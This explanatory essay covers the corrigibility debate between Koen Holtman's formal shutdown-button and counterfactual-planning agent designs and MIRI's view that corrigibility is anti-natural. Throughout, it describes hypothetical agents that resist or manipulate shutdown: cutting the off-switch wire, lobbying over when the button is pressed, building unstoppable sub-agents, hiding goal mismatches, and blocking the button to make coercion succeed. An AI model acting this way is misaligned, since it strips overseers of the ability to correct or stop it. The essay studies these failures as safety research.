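# Koen Holtman's case that corrigibility is solvable, and his dispute with MIRI's sceptics

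## The shutdown problem and the two positions

An AI agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people stop it or change its goals. Simple software is corrigible by default, because a programmer who finds a bug can halt the program and rewrite it. Corrigibility becomes hard to secure when an agent can foresee the interruption and act to prevent it, for example by disabling its shutdown code or persuading its operators not to shut it down. Writers on AI safety disagree about what else the term should cover.

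Koen Holtman, an independent researcher and systems architect in Eindhoven, has published formal agent designs that he says solve large parts of this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks corrigibility conflicts with how powerful goal-directed reasoning works, and that the solutions published so far would fail on a powerful agent.

The technical term "corrigibility" dates from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presented the first of several designs for corrigible agents that he published up to 2021. Late that year, transcripts of Yudkowsky's conversations about AI risk appeared online, and Holtman disputed his remarks on corrigibility in a comment thread that Yudkowsky joined. Yudkowsky repeated his view in a 2022 list of "lethalities", and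 MIRI restated it in 2025 in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Why an agent would resist its off switch

Suppose an agent runs a workshop and its only goal is to make titanium cubes. Its reward function, which scores each step, gives one point per cube. Its utility is the total of these points over time, without the discount that designers usually apply to later points. Left alone for 100 hours, the agent will make 100 cubes. But its operators plan to check on it at hour 50, and there is an even chance that they will switch it off then, so its expected total is 75 cubes. Cutting the wire to the off switch would take five hours of work but guarantee 95 cubes, so an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility will cut the wire.

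The agent's calculation doesn't involve fear of death. The operators' plans for hour 50 also make little difference. If they intend to reprogram the agent to make steel cubes, the count of titanium cubes still stops at 50, so the agent has the same reason to keep them out.

The argument applies to any consequentialist agent, meaning one that chooses the actions it predicts will best serve its goal. Such an agent needs a world model to predict the results of its actions, and a good enough model will include the off switch as one more thing that affects how well the agent achieves its goal. Understanding people better does not help. As Soares and colleagues pointed out, an agent may learn that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, but it will still judge the proposed correction by its current goal, and so count it as a loss. It may then have reason to hide the mismatch until it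 is strong enough to resist openly.

### Five conditions, and designs that fail them

Soares and colleagues (three at MIRI and one, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) set a demanding standard. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and they rejected designs that leave the incentive in place and restrain it. They compared such designs to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. Penalties for deception fail their standard. An agent with a motive to mislead its programmers will look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception misses, and even if it finds none, its makers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them.

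They were also dissatisfied with the idea of making the agent unsure of its goal. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it work out how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

To have something small enough to prove theorems about, they turned to an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function, they proposed, must meet at least five conditions, which they called desiderata:

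1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too. (A sub-agent is a second autonomous system that the agent builds or starts, and it may keep running after the agent stops.)
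5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal goal.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later described the problem more briefly, as designing an agent that shuts down on command, does not try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He regards this as more an engineering problem than a philosophical one. His version has no separate clause for sub-agents, although they cause much of the difficulty.

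In the 2015 model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The obvious utility function gives the agent a score N for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and a score S for shutting down properly if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent a press if S is too low, and to cause one if S is too high. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

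The two payoffs therefore have to match, and they have to go on matching as the agent's fortunes change. A lottery win, for example, would raise N and make shutdown costly again. Adapting a technique of Armstrong's, the four added a correction to the shutdown score:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. The correction, which Holtman calls a balancing term, adds the utility the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. This makes the agent indifferent to the button. Its expected utility no longer depends on whether the button is pressed, so it will not use resources to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down on command, because f depends only on the first action and cannot change which second action scores best.

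An awkward consequence of this apparent success is that the agent now ranks its first actions by E[N | no press, a] alone, exactly as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button.

Suppose the agent is writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt on a shutdown signal takes a little extra work, which helps only if the shutdown button is pressed. The agent gives no weight to that possibility, so it will skip the work, however little is needed and however bad the outcome. The design therefore fails the fourth desideratum outright.

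The other failure can be shown with a coin toss, where N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the button now stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. So it builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". In a more complex environment, such an agent might commit itself to destructive acts after every setback, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases.

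These proofs concern particular designs, and the paper does not prove that every design must fail. It suggests that some form of counterfactual reasoning might cure the coin problem, but calls the sub-agent problem "trickier to fix". It also finds a tension between the fourth desideratum and the fifth, because it is unclear how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its machinery stoppable if it is otherwise meant to maximise N. Nor does the paper settle what S should contain. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by dropping its tools at once, but if it takes the building down first, it has to keep parts of itself running for days. The paper leaves the problem "wide-open".

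### Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility is anti-natural

In one of the late-2021 transcripts, Yudkowsky said that corrigibility is "anticonvergent / anticoherent" for a powerful generator of plans, a stronger claim than that some designs had failed. Convergent sub-goals are those shared by agents with very different final goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. An anticonvergent property conflicts with these sub-goals.

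Coherence is harder to define, and Yudkowsky has admitted that he struggles to explain it. Roughly, an agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe it as maximising one utility function. In his September 2021 talks with Richard Ngo, who was more hopeful, Yudkowsky gave the example of an incoherent trader who trades five apples for something, exchanges it for two oranges, and exchanges the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. He argued that training on difficult tasks tends to remove this sort of waste until the separate parts of a system's thinking work toward the same ends, even though no part of it computes a utility function. But the more an agent resembles a utility maximiser, the more it resembles the one in the cube workshop.

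Ngo suggested that an AI might surpass people in understanding the world while being much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that understanding could so easily be separated from the inclination to act. He said that training that produces a superb driver of red cars produces something very close to a driver of blue cars, whether or not anyone wanted that. In his view, the same search for workable plans that solves hard problems also finds the way past an off switch.

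Yudkowsky's 2022 list called corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", explaining that an agent cannot bring the coffee if it is dead. He added that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that accepts shutdown but does not actively seek it. He also warned that many of the lines of reasoning that lead to resistance may first appear only at high levels of intelligence, in which case tests on weaker systems will miss them. Developers must train an AI while its mistakes are still survivable and then rely on it where they are not, and he does not expect corrigibility learned in training to survive that change.

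He does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. In the talks with Ngo, he said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might well contain simple methods that work. He doubts that people will find them in time. He was curt about outsiders' work, saying, without naming anyone, that MIRI had "considered and dismissed" their solutions as "trivially failing to scale to powerful agents".

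MIRI kept the word "anti-natural" in 2025 and explained it in plainer terms. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page of the resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that solving real problems is largely a matter of getting round obstacles, and that the kind of thinking that gets round a technical obstacle will also get round a programmer's guardrail. Developers can try to make exceptions for moments of correction, but MIRI expects these to be fragile. An AI trained to behave corrigibly may also acquire only a brittle proxy for corrigibility, which produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour once the AI is smarter. MIRI concluded that trying to build an AI that is both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one quality or both. It allowed that researchers many decades from now might do better.

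A companion page, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, describes the search that led to this pessimism. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody produced a really good idea. MIRI treats the trouble in toy models as a sign of worse trouble in real systems, though it concedes that the field has received far less effort than, say, string theory. It also regrets having presented the problem as one about shutdown. It wanted an agent that lets people add one more piece of information to its preferences, and does not remove the mechanism for doing so, manipulate the answer, or predict what people will say and then ignore them when they object.

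MIRI's case relies heavily on these failed attempts. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints the two pages, quotes an earlier draft in which MIRI called the intuitions it had gained from this research "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence". Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, is less confident. He replied to the post that he does not see why Soares and Yudkowsky are so sure that anti-naturality will prevail in practice, although he too considers the attempt to build corrigible agents extremely risky.

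### What Holtman claims

Holtman recognised himself as one of the outsiders Yudkowsky had dismissed, and said this was where things got "somewhat personal". He had published papers and a series of forum posts in which he claimed to solve "large chunks" of the corrigibility problem, but he denied ever claiming that he had "totally just solved" it.

Holtman's 2019 paper describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" utility maximisers, so it sets no limit on capability. The layer is meant to make an agent corrigible, which Holtman defines as not resisting attempts by authorised parties to alter the goals and constraints it started with. He proves his result within a formal model of such agents, but it does not ensure that their goals are good. He has said that other parts of alignment may be very expensive, in particular the monitoring needed to ensure that an AI benefits people rather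 than merely exploiting loopholes in its reward function. For corrigibility in the 2015 sense, he put the extra engineering effort in current systems at "low to non-existent" and guessed that it would stay low.

The 2019 design adds balancing terms to the reward function. Later designs change the world model so that it misdescribes the agent's own compute core, the hardware and software that choose its actions. Holtman says such agents have no *direct* incentive to control the button, meaning one that comes from how a press affects their reward. They can still have an indirect incentive if controlling the button helps with something else. For example, the cube-making agent might be completely indifferent to shutdown but still take the button apart for the titanium in its housing.

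Holtman came to the subject from safety engineering for physical systems, where engineers usually reduce a risk to an acceptable level and then ask what happens if the safeguard fails. He has written that every corrigibility solution he has seen leaves some doubt, and that designers should therefore combine several. He suggests, for example, having one group of people train an agent through feedback while a second group, which never talks to the first, only watches and controls the stop button. If the agent deceives or wears down the first group, the second can still act. He also says the whole approach could fail if a future kind of machine learning surpassed everything else and was incompatible with every known corrigibility technique. He gives that "a fairly low probability", but thinks any serious map of the routes to disaster has to include it.

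Holtman and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that the common picture of an advanced AI as a coherent utility maximiser contradicts the common picture of a corrigible one. Yudkowsky thinks the contradiction shows how deep the problem is, while Holtman considers it easy to resolve once designers stop assuming that every advanced AI must satisfy the coherence theorems, which humans do not satisfy.

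## Cancelling the incentive to influence the button, and the problem of sub-agents

Holtman's 2019 agent is still a utility maximiser, but he used Stuart Armstrong's indifference method to change the reward it receives when someone presses the button.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) adjusted the AI's values so that it would gain nothing by stopping its own shutdown. He imagined the shutdown signal travelling along a wire to a point where a chance event either blocks it or, almost always, lets it through. The designers set the AI's utility for each world in which the signal gets through equal to its utility for the matching world in which it does not. The AI then has nothing to gain by stopping the signal, and in practice the shutdown works. Armstrong rejected the more obvious idea of making the AI believe that nobody will ever press its off switch,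 because "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms and planting a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

Armstrong extended the method to an agent that changes from one goal to another, adding a balancing term at the change so that the agent loses nothing by changing. He acknowledged that such an agent might still dismantle its button for raw materials or create sub-agents that do not accept new goals.

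### The car factory

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars in each, either petrol or electric. A petrol car earns 2 before the button press and -2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. People are turning against petrol cars, and they will press the button after the sixth step if the agent doesn't interfere. But the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby, which makes the press happen earlier or later. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one such action moves the press.

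Holtman ran this world in a simulator where the agent predicts everything perfectly and always finds the best plan. The runs therefore show what an ideal maximiser would do in a very small world, and are not evidence about trained systems. Without any correction, the agent lobbied for delay at every power above zero that he tried. At powers of 1.5 and more, the button was never pressed within the 25 steps. At a power of 5, the agent needed to lobby only once every five steps to prevent the press.

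Designers could try to remove the incentive by adjusting the rewards. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stopped lobbying when an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designers would have to find this exact balance before switching the agent on, and if people left the choice until the press, the agent could lobby over that as well. Holtman credits Armstrong with the way out, which is to have the agent work out the balance itself when the press comes:

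f_c = V(R'_N) − V(R_S)

R'_N is the reward function in force before the press, and R_S is the one in force after it. The prime indicates that R'_N includes g_c, a small addition to the normal rewards that matters for sub-agents. V is the total discounted reward that an agent guided only by a given reward function could expect from this point on. The agent receives f_c once, at the press. As in the 2015 correction, the first part compensates the agent for the rewards it loses through the press, and the second deducts what it is about to earn under the new reward function. Without the deduction, the agent would collect both the compensation and the new rewards, and would want the press to come early.

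As an invented example, suppose the factory has four steps left and there is no discounting. Ten petrol cars earn 20 points a step before the button is pressed, and ten electric cars earn 10 points a step afterwards.

| When the press comes | Points from cars | Balancing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 80 |
| After step 2 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 |
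| After step 3 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 |
| Never | 80 | none | 80 |

To lobby, the agent must give up making one petrol car, worth 2 points. Without the balancing term, delaying the button press by a step gains it 10 points, so lobbying is worthwhile. With the term, the agent gets 80 points no matter when the button is pressed, so lobbying would only lose it 2 points. The agent still obeys the button once it is pressed, because the balancing term is by then a fixed sum, as in the 2015 design.

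Holtman confirmed this in simulations at lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each time, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps, did no lobbying, and switched to electric cars after the button press.

Holtman's correction term differs from the 2015 one mainly in where the calculation starts. Soares and colleagues started from the action before the button press, on the condition that nobody presses. Holtman's simulated agent can foresee the press with certainty, so that condition can have probability zero, which leaves any expectation that depends on it undefined, much like a division by zero. Holtman's term avoids this by starting from the state of the world when the button is pressed.

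Holtman's design also removes most of the trouble with the coin toss. In his simulation, agents could take a gamble that yielded 20 cars for a win and none for a loss, and could build an arm to press the button if they lost. An agent with the 2015 correction gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent declined at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%, so it judged the gamble on its odds alone. But when it accepted, it also built the arm, which violates the third desideratum (no incentive to cause a press). Building the arm took no resources in this simulation. Holtman's remedy is to make it take real resources, so that an agent that can gamble without an arm will do so.

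### What the proof assumes

Holtman proved that the agent acts before the button press exactly as if R'_N were its only reward function, and afterwards exactly as if R_S were. This covers the first desideratum (obeying the button) and the fifth (otherwise pursuing the normal goal). The proof requires that the agent choose, in every situation, an action that leaves its reward function intact, that the rewards not depend on which reward function the agent carries, and that the world around the agent not react to which one it carries.

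Holtman found that an agent can exploit the absence of the last of these conditions. Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects its compute core and cripples electric car production if it finds R_S alone installed there. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent carries the full reward function, including the balancing term. But the agent imagined in the calculation of V(R_S) carries R_S alone, so the device cripples its production and V(R_S) falls. The real agent then loses less at the press than it should. With the invented numbers, if V(R_S) fell to zero, a press after step 2 would bring 100 points instead of 80, and a press after step 1 would bring 110. In the simulations, the agent did build the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman fixed this by changing the reward function the imagined agents carry. The repaired design needs only a version of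 the first condition.

Holtman doubts that any design can guarantee corrigibility without an assumption about what the agent's environment contains. No agent will stay corrigible if an unstoppable weasel chews the wiring in its compute core. In his subtler example, a cat appears just before the third step and offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its altered successor began lobbying at once.

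The original agent is indifferent to when the button is pressed. This keeps it from resisting the button, but also gives it little reason to value its own indifference. If its successor lobbies to delay the press, the original agent loses only the production that the successor wastes on lobbying.

A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the offer needed to sway the agent from 6 cars to 5,006, since each petrol car earns 2 points. Holtman warns against making such a penalty too large. The agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter its reward function could extort cars from it, even if the threat was not very believable. The first condition is therefore partly an assumption about the agent's surroundings, including what others can offer it.

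### Other reasons to interfere

The balancing term removes the direct incentive to control the button, and an indirect one can remain. Holtman tested this by giving the agent an action that disabled the button and changed car production in that step by a small factor. If production fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If production was unchanged, it was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, disabling the button became one of its best moves. (Pressing the button itself for the same gain was equally good.)

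Holtman's answer is to make interference difficult. For example, the compute core could check for regular messages giving permission to continue, signed with a secret key held at a remote operations centre. People would press the "button" by telling the centre to stop sending the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre, and either should take far more resources than the agent would gain. Holtman also suggests penalising the agent when anything enters a safety zone around the hardware, though he accepts that the agent may find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

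The second and third desiderata, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press, depend largely on these measures. Holtman expects them to work "with a high likelihood", which is a reasonable standard in safety engineering but weaker than the result for the balancing term. The balancing term cancels the direct incentive however much lobbying power the agent has, whereas a lock works only if the agent would lose more by breaking it than it would gain, and a more capable agent may find an easier way in.

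Holtman's follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), replaced the button with an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. They no longer have to decide in advance what a safe shutdown involves, which the 2015 paper had left open. A balancing term again compensates the agent for each change.

He then gave the people in the factory world a second response. If they update the rewards and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken and, about three steps later, attack the factory and destroy its petrol car equipment. The real agent obeys the update, so the attack never happens. But the balancing term makes the agent plan as if its current rewards would last forever, so in its plans it ignores the update and the people attack. Delaying the update would delay that attack, so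 the agent lobbied for delay at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8.

Above that range the lobbying disappeared. A very persuasive agent can put off lobbying until after the update, and by then the real agent has new rewards and no reason to lobby. Holtman found it encouraging that the safety layer worked better at high power. But the pattern depends on the details of one toy world, such as how soon the attack comes, so it does not show that more capable agents will generally lobby less.

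In the revised version of the 2019 paper, Holtman acknowledged that an agent can provably satisfy all his desiderata, as he formalised them, and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". The agent lobbies because of how people would react in a future that will not occur, even though it is indifferent to the new reward function itself. He was exploring ways to reduce this remaining incentive, but did not know whether designers could ever remove it completely in real-life cases.

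### Successors and sub-agents

Planning as if nobody will press the button also causes the sub-agent problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief", because the agent behaves as if an event could never happen, even if it knows otherwise. Holtman calls it "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to civil servants who keep awarding solar panel grants under the old rules until the policy changes, even when they know the grants do not work. In one simulation, just before the button was pressed, the agent halted production to build extra petrol car equipment that it then never used.

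The fourth desideratum requires both successors and sub-agents to obey shutdown commands, and the 2019 design does much better on successors than on sub-agents. In the 2015 model, the utility function is outside the modelled world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman blamed the negative 2015 result partly on this choice. He put the reward function inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it or lose it, and had the agent judge any successor by the agent's own current rewards.

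The balancing term gives the agent a reason to keep even the part of its reward function that applies after the press. In the invented example, a press after step 2 deducts the 20 points that a proper R_S agent would earn. If the agent had tampered with R_S so that its successor built a worse mix of cars and earned only 10 by the original scoring, the total would fall from 80 to 70. Holtman proved that this incentive exists whenever a press has some chance of happening.

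Sub-agents are a harder problem. Holtman let the agent build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars and has its own controller. The agent could choose a controller that obeys its stop signal or one that ignores it, and both cost the same. The agent without a balancing term chose the stoppable line, because it foresaw that it would lose points for making petrol cars after the button was pressed. The agent with the balancing term was indifferent between the two, because the term that corrected its incentive to lobby also removed its reason to prefer the stoppable line.

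Holtman tried two remedies. The first, cutting the balancing term to 90% of its value, made the agent choose the stoppable line but also brought back some lobbying. The better remedy, g_c, deducts 10,000 points at any step before the button press if V(R_S) is below 5. V(R_S) is the number of points an agent could earn if it took over with the rewards that apply after the press.

He had designed g_c to fix a different fault. The corrected agent would not give up a single car to prevent a breakdown that would end electric car production, because it expected no future use for electric cars. He therefore added a sixth desideratum, that the agent must maintain the equipment it will need after the press. But g_c also discourages the agent from making the second line unstoppable. An unstoppable line would lose 20 points a step after the press, more than the 10 that electric cars bring in, so V(R_S)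 would be negative and the penalty would apply. With g_c in place, the agent built the stoppable line. It did not start lobbying again, because the penalty does not depend on when the press comes.

This works only because R_S counts petrol cars. If the second line made petrol engines instead, an unstoppable engine factory would incur no penalty under R_S and would not trigger g_c, because engines are not cars. None of the agents Holtman tested has a built-in reason to make such a factory stoppable. Any large project has many intermediate products, and a reward function that scores finished results will not count most of them.

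Designers could penalise every unstoppable sub-agent directly, but they would then have to define "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Holtman illustrates the difficulty with a hobby club that the agent subsidises, whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy. It is much less clear whether it should disband the club, or stop the members from founding another with their own money. Holtman suggests that property rights might offer a starting point for drawing these boundaries, and that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without.

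In the end, Holtman relies mainly on an incentive he expects to emerge without special design. An agent in an uncertain world does not know which sub-goals it will have later, so it should prefer sub-agents it can stop and redirect. In the 2019 paper, he assumes that this incentive will be enough. On that basis, he counts the fourth desideratum as met, and therefore all six.

That conclusion is too strong for sub-agents working on intermediate tasks. Holtman's argument is plausible, but it concerns only what is convenient for the main agent. An agent may want to be able to redirect its engine factory and still have no reason to halt it when people press the button, because R_S neither rewards nor penalises making engines. An agent can even have an incentive to create a sub-agent that can't be stopped. Holtman noted in his 2020 paper that this can be a winning move in some competitive situations,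 and he described the mathematics of sub-agent safety as "still largely open".

Other forms of indifference have the same weakness. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a deliberately naive form, in which an AI system that shuts down receives a reward equal to what it expected to get once it had reached the button. This failed to make systems preserve their shutdown behaviour in sub-agents.

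In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) no longer counted the matter as settled, writing that the general problem of stopping any possible sub-agents in an emergency is "still unsolved". He explained that an agent builds a sub-agent to score better on its own reward function, and that the sub-agent is unlikely to have safety interlocks because they do not improve that score.

One of his 2021 designs offers partial protection through an interlock that shuts the agent down when its expected utility, including any contribution from sub-agents, passes a set limit. If a planned sub-agent would make the combination too powerful, the interlock can stop the main agent before it finishes building the sub-agent. But if the combination passes the limit only after the sub-agent has started, the interlock stops the main agent and leaves the sub-agent running.

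## Planning with a deliberately inaccurate world model, and the exchange with Yudkowsky

In his January 2021 paper, Holtman changed the agent's world model rather than its reward function, a method he calls counterfactual planning. The agent acts and gathers observations in the learning world, which for a deployed system is the real world. It decides what to do using a planning world, a model it rebuilds at every time step. Where an ordinary agent would use its best forecast of the real world, a counterfactual planner uses a model that is wrong in some respect its designers chose.

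A simple example is an agent that runs indefinitely but plans as if the world will end after a fixed number of steps. It never acts for the sake of benefits that would come later than that, which makes its plans easier for people to oversee.

### A stop button that has no effect in the plan

Holtman's stop-button agent has a mode, "go" or "stop". When someone presses the button, software in the compute core sets the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent performs only a null action. A more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine. The planning world has no such mode, so if someone presses the button there, the modelled agent carries on.

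At each time step, the real agent does the following:

1. From its record of past observations, it learns a function that predicts how its surroundings respond to an action.
2. It builds a planning world from this function, the current state of its surroundings and its reward function.
3. It finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most in the planning world.
4. It takes the action this policy prescribes, unless its mode is "stop".

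Under this design, the cube-making agent would no longer have a reason to cut the wire to its off switch. In a planning world where the switch does nothing, leaving the wire alone yields all 100 cubes and cutting it yields 95. The agent therefore leaves the wire alone, so the switch still works in the real world.

Holtman argues that only the modelled agent has the reward function, while the real agent carries out whatever action the planning calculation returns. He therefore calls it compelling but wrong to reason that a clever enough agent will see the button as an obstacle to its reward. One can also describe the real agent as a maximiser by assigning it a reward function that equals 1 whenever it does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, but Holtman points out that this makes any behaviour economically rational.

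### Ten paperclips against 10^10000

The paper's other main design is a new version of the 2020 agent with an input terminal for its reward function. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use its actuators to type into the terminal a new reward function that gives 10^10000 points a step regardless of what happens.

| Planner | Action | Reward this step | Reward next step |
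|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 |
| Ordinary | Type in the new function | 0 | 10^10000 |
| Counterfactual | Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 |
| Counterfactual | Type in the new function | 0 | at most 10 |

The ordinary planner scores each future step by whatever function the terminal will hold at that step, so it gives up 10 points now to gain 10^10000 later. It would also fight anyone in its way, because even a 1% chance of winning is worth 10^9998 points.

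The counterfactual planner scores every future step by the function the terminal holds now, so it gains nothing and loses 10 paperclips if it types in a new one. People can still change its goal, because the agent reads the terminal again at the next real step and builds its next planning world around the function it finds there.

Holtman says this agent behaves exactly like his 2020 design with a balancing term, so the two designs share their side effects. The newer design is easier to understand because a diagram of the planning world shows that no path leads from the future terminal signal to the reward, whereas the earlier design relied on dense proofs.

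The agent is indifferent only to the signal, though, and could still use the terminal itself for its metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap and spare parts closer to it.

### When blocking the button still pays

A harder case is an agent that wants paperclips and might consider threatening to kill everyone who refuses to help make them. The people in its planning world are models of real people, so they presumably expect the stop button to work and will try to press it before they give in. Holtman accepts that the threat is then more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks access to the button. The agent would do this even though the button cannot stop it in the planning world, because blocking access changes how people respond.

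Holtman wants overseers to watch for this move and press the button in time. If the agent forecasts that they always will, it has no reason to try. If it finds a plan with a good chance of success, the interlock on expected utility is a second line of defence, since a very promising plan for coercion may trigger a shutdown before the agent takes the first step. If no shutdown is triggered, he writes, "the agent has become unsafe".

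This is a serious gap, because a more capable agent should win more of these races. The utility limit helps most against plans with very high expected utility. A modest act of coercion might have no higher expected utility than honest work, and designers then couldn't set the limit low enough to rule out the coercion without also ruling out the work.

Designers who can read and edit the planning world can also give the modelled people weapons or allies that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. Holtman warns that this might make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, because of the way modelled people react when their terminal doesn't work. Hiding some of people's real weapons from the agent works better with that design.

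### The exchange in late 2021

Holtman tried to interest MIRI in his results around 2019 but failed. When he commented on the transcripts in late 2021, he said he did not expect to change Yudkowsky's mind and was writing for other readers.

Holtman opened by arguing that an advanced AI need not satisfy every coherence theorem. He said that almost no AI system then in use satisfied them all, since those systems did not resist their off switches. He added that anyone who treats coherence as an axiom can reject every proposed solution without examining it, because each will violate the axiom somewhere. His complaint about method is fair, but the behaviour of 2021 systems is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns much more capable systems.

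Yudkowsky replied by describing two faults he had seen in earlier proposals. Some designs in effect assign the button press a probability of zero, and such an agent tends to redesign itself without the button, which it sees as useless. Others act as if a press had a fixed probability of, say, 10%. Such an agent expects to gain by committing to cause a press if perpetual motion is impossible, because it would then calculate a nearly 90% chance that perpetual motion is possible.

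He then turned to what he called the deeper problem. He doubted that trained corrigibility would survive the move from safe training to dangerous tasks such as designing nanotechnology. A weak AI can be made to think that 2 + 2 = 5, but he suspected that a much more intelligent version would start to act as if the answer were 4.

Yudkowsky asked Holtman which coherence constraint Holtman meant to violate, and what shutdown behaviour would follow. He also listed three replies he might give. The design might not do what Holtman thought, or the violation might be too large for a trained patch to survive an increase in intelligence. Or the idea might work in principle, although Yudkowsky could not see how to get it into a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program that learns its own world model. He would count the last of these as a large advance on 2015.

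Holtman answered that the constraint requires an agent to have an accurate model of its own compute core. His agent plans with a model in which the core contains different software that ignores the stop signal and keeps maximising utility. He called this a "very specific and targeted form of incoherence" and said it was far less dangerous than bad arithmetic.

Holtman described two ways to build such an agent. Developers could train it in a simulator where the core really does ignore the button, then switch off learning before release. He thought many existing systems got their corrigibility this way, but found the method unsatisfying in theory. He preferred to let the agent keep learning about the real world outside its core and insert what it learns into a larger model whose description of the core is false.

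Holtman's agent has one of the two faults Yudkowsky described. It plans as if no button press could ever stop it, and Holtman acknowledged in his answer that it is indifferent to the fate of its button. But it gains nothing from the perpetual-motion trick. The agent forecasts button presses as well as it can and treats them as harmless, so arranging for a press in bad cases does not make those cases less likely.

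The arithmetic comparison is harder to assess. It fits a falsehood that a system has learned and that further learning will test. In Holtman's preferred design, the falsehood is in the part the designers wrote, which assumes that the agent's actions always come from its best policy. This is true until the button is pressed, and the agent then stops planning, so no failed prediction ever counts against the assumption.

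Yudkowsky later wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of lethalities, that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at a badly chosen utility function. By that standard, the false description of the core is more like a goal than a belief, and greater intelligence alone gives the agent no reason to correct it.

But this defence assumes that training leaves the planning procedure as the designers wrote it. If developers train the whole system on its results, with shutdowns during training, versions that avoid shutdown will tend to score higher. Yudkowsky's remark about MuZero points to this difficulty. Holtman says his planners are natural modifications of systems that learn a world model and plan with it. He concedes that in other kinds of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), simply rewarding the desired behaviour might take a completely impractical amount of training.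 He recommends a specific adaptation for each architecture, which he considers very straightforward for the stop button.

Yudkowsky did not reply to Holtman's explanation in the thread. In 2022 he repeated the comparison in *AGI Ruin*, this time describing a system that has learned the rules of arithmetic and must be made to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He wrote that developers might train a system to do this on familiar problems, but that it would very probably break on new ones. The argument is still about trained exceptions, so it applies much more directly to Holtman's simulator method than to the design Holtman preferred.

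### Can the agent learn about its own core?

One of the other readers who responded to Holtman expected the proposal to work only until the AI "looks at itself". The reader argued that an AI unable to learn about itself at that point would hardly be a general intelligence, while one that could would remove the stop device or build a copy of itself with a correct world model.

Holtman replied that any reinforcement learning agent could in principle learn about itself. The agent's record includes its past actions and the states in which it took them, so a second learning system could use it to predict the agent's future actions. The designer decides whether to build that second system and what to do with its output, and none of the planning worlds in Holtman's paper uses it. He also denied that a useful advanced AI must have every human cognitive ability.

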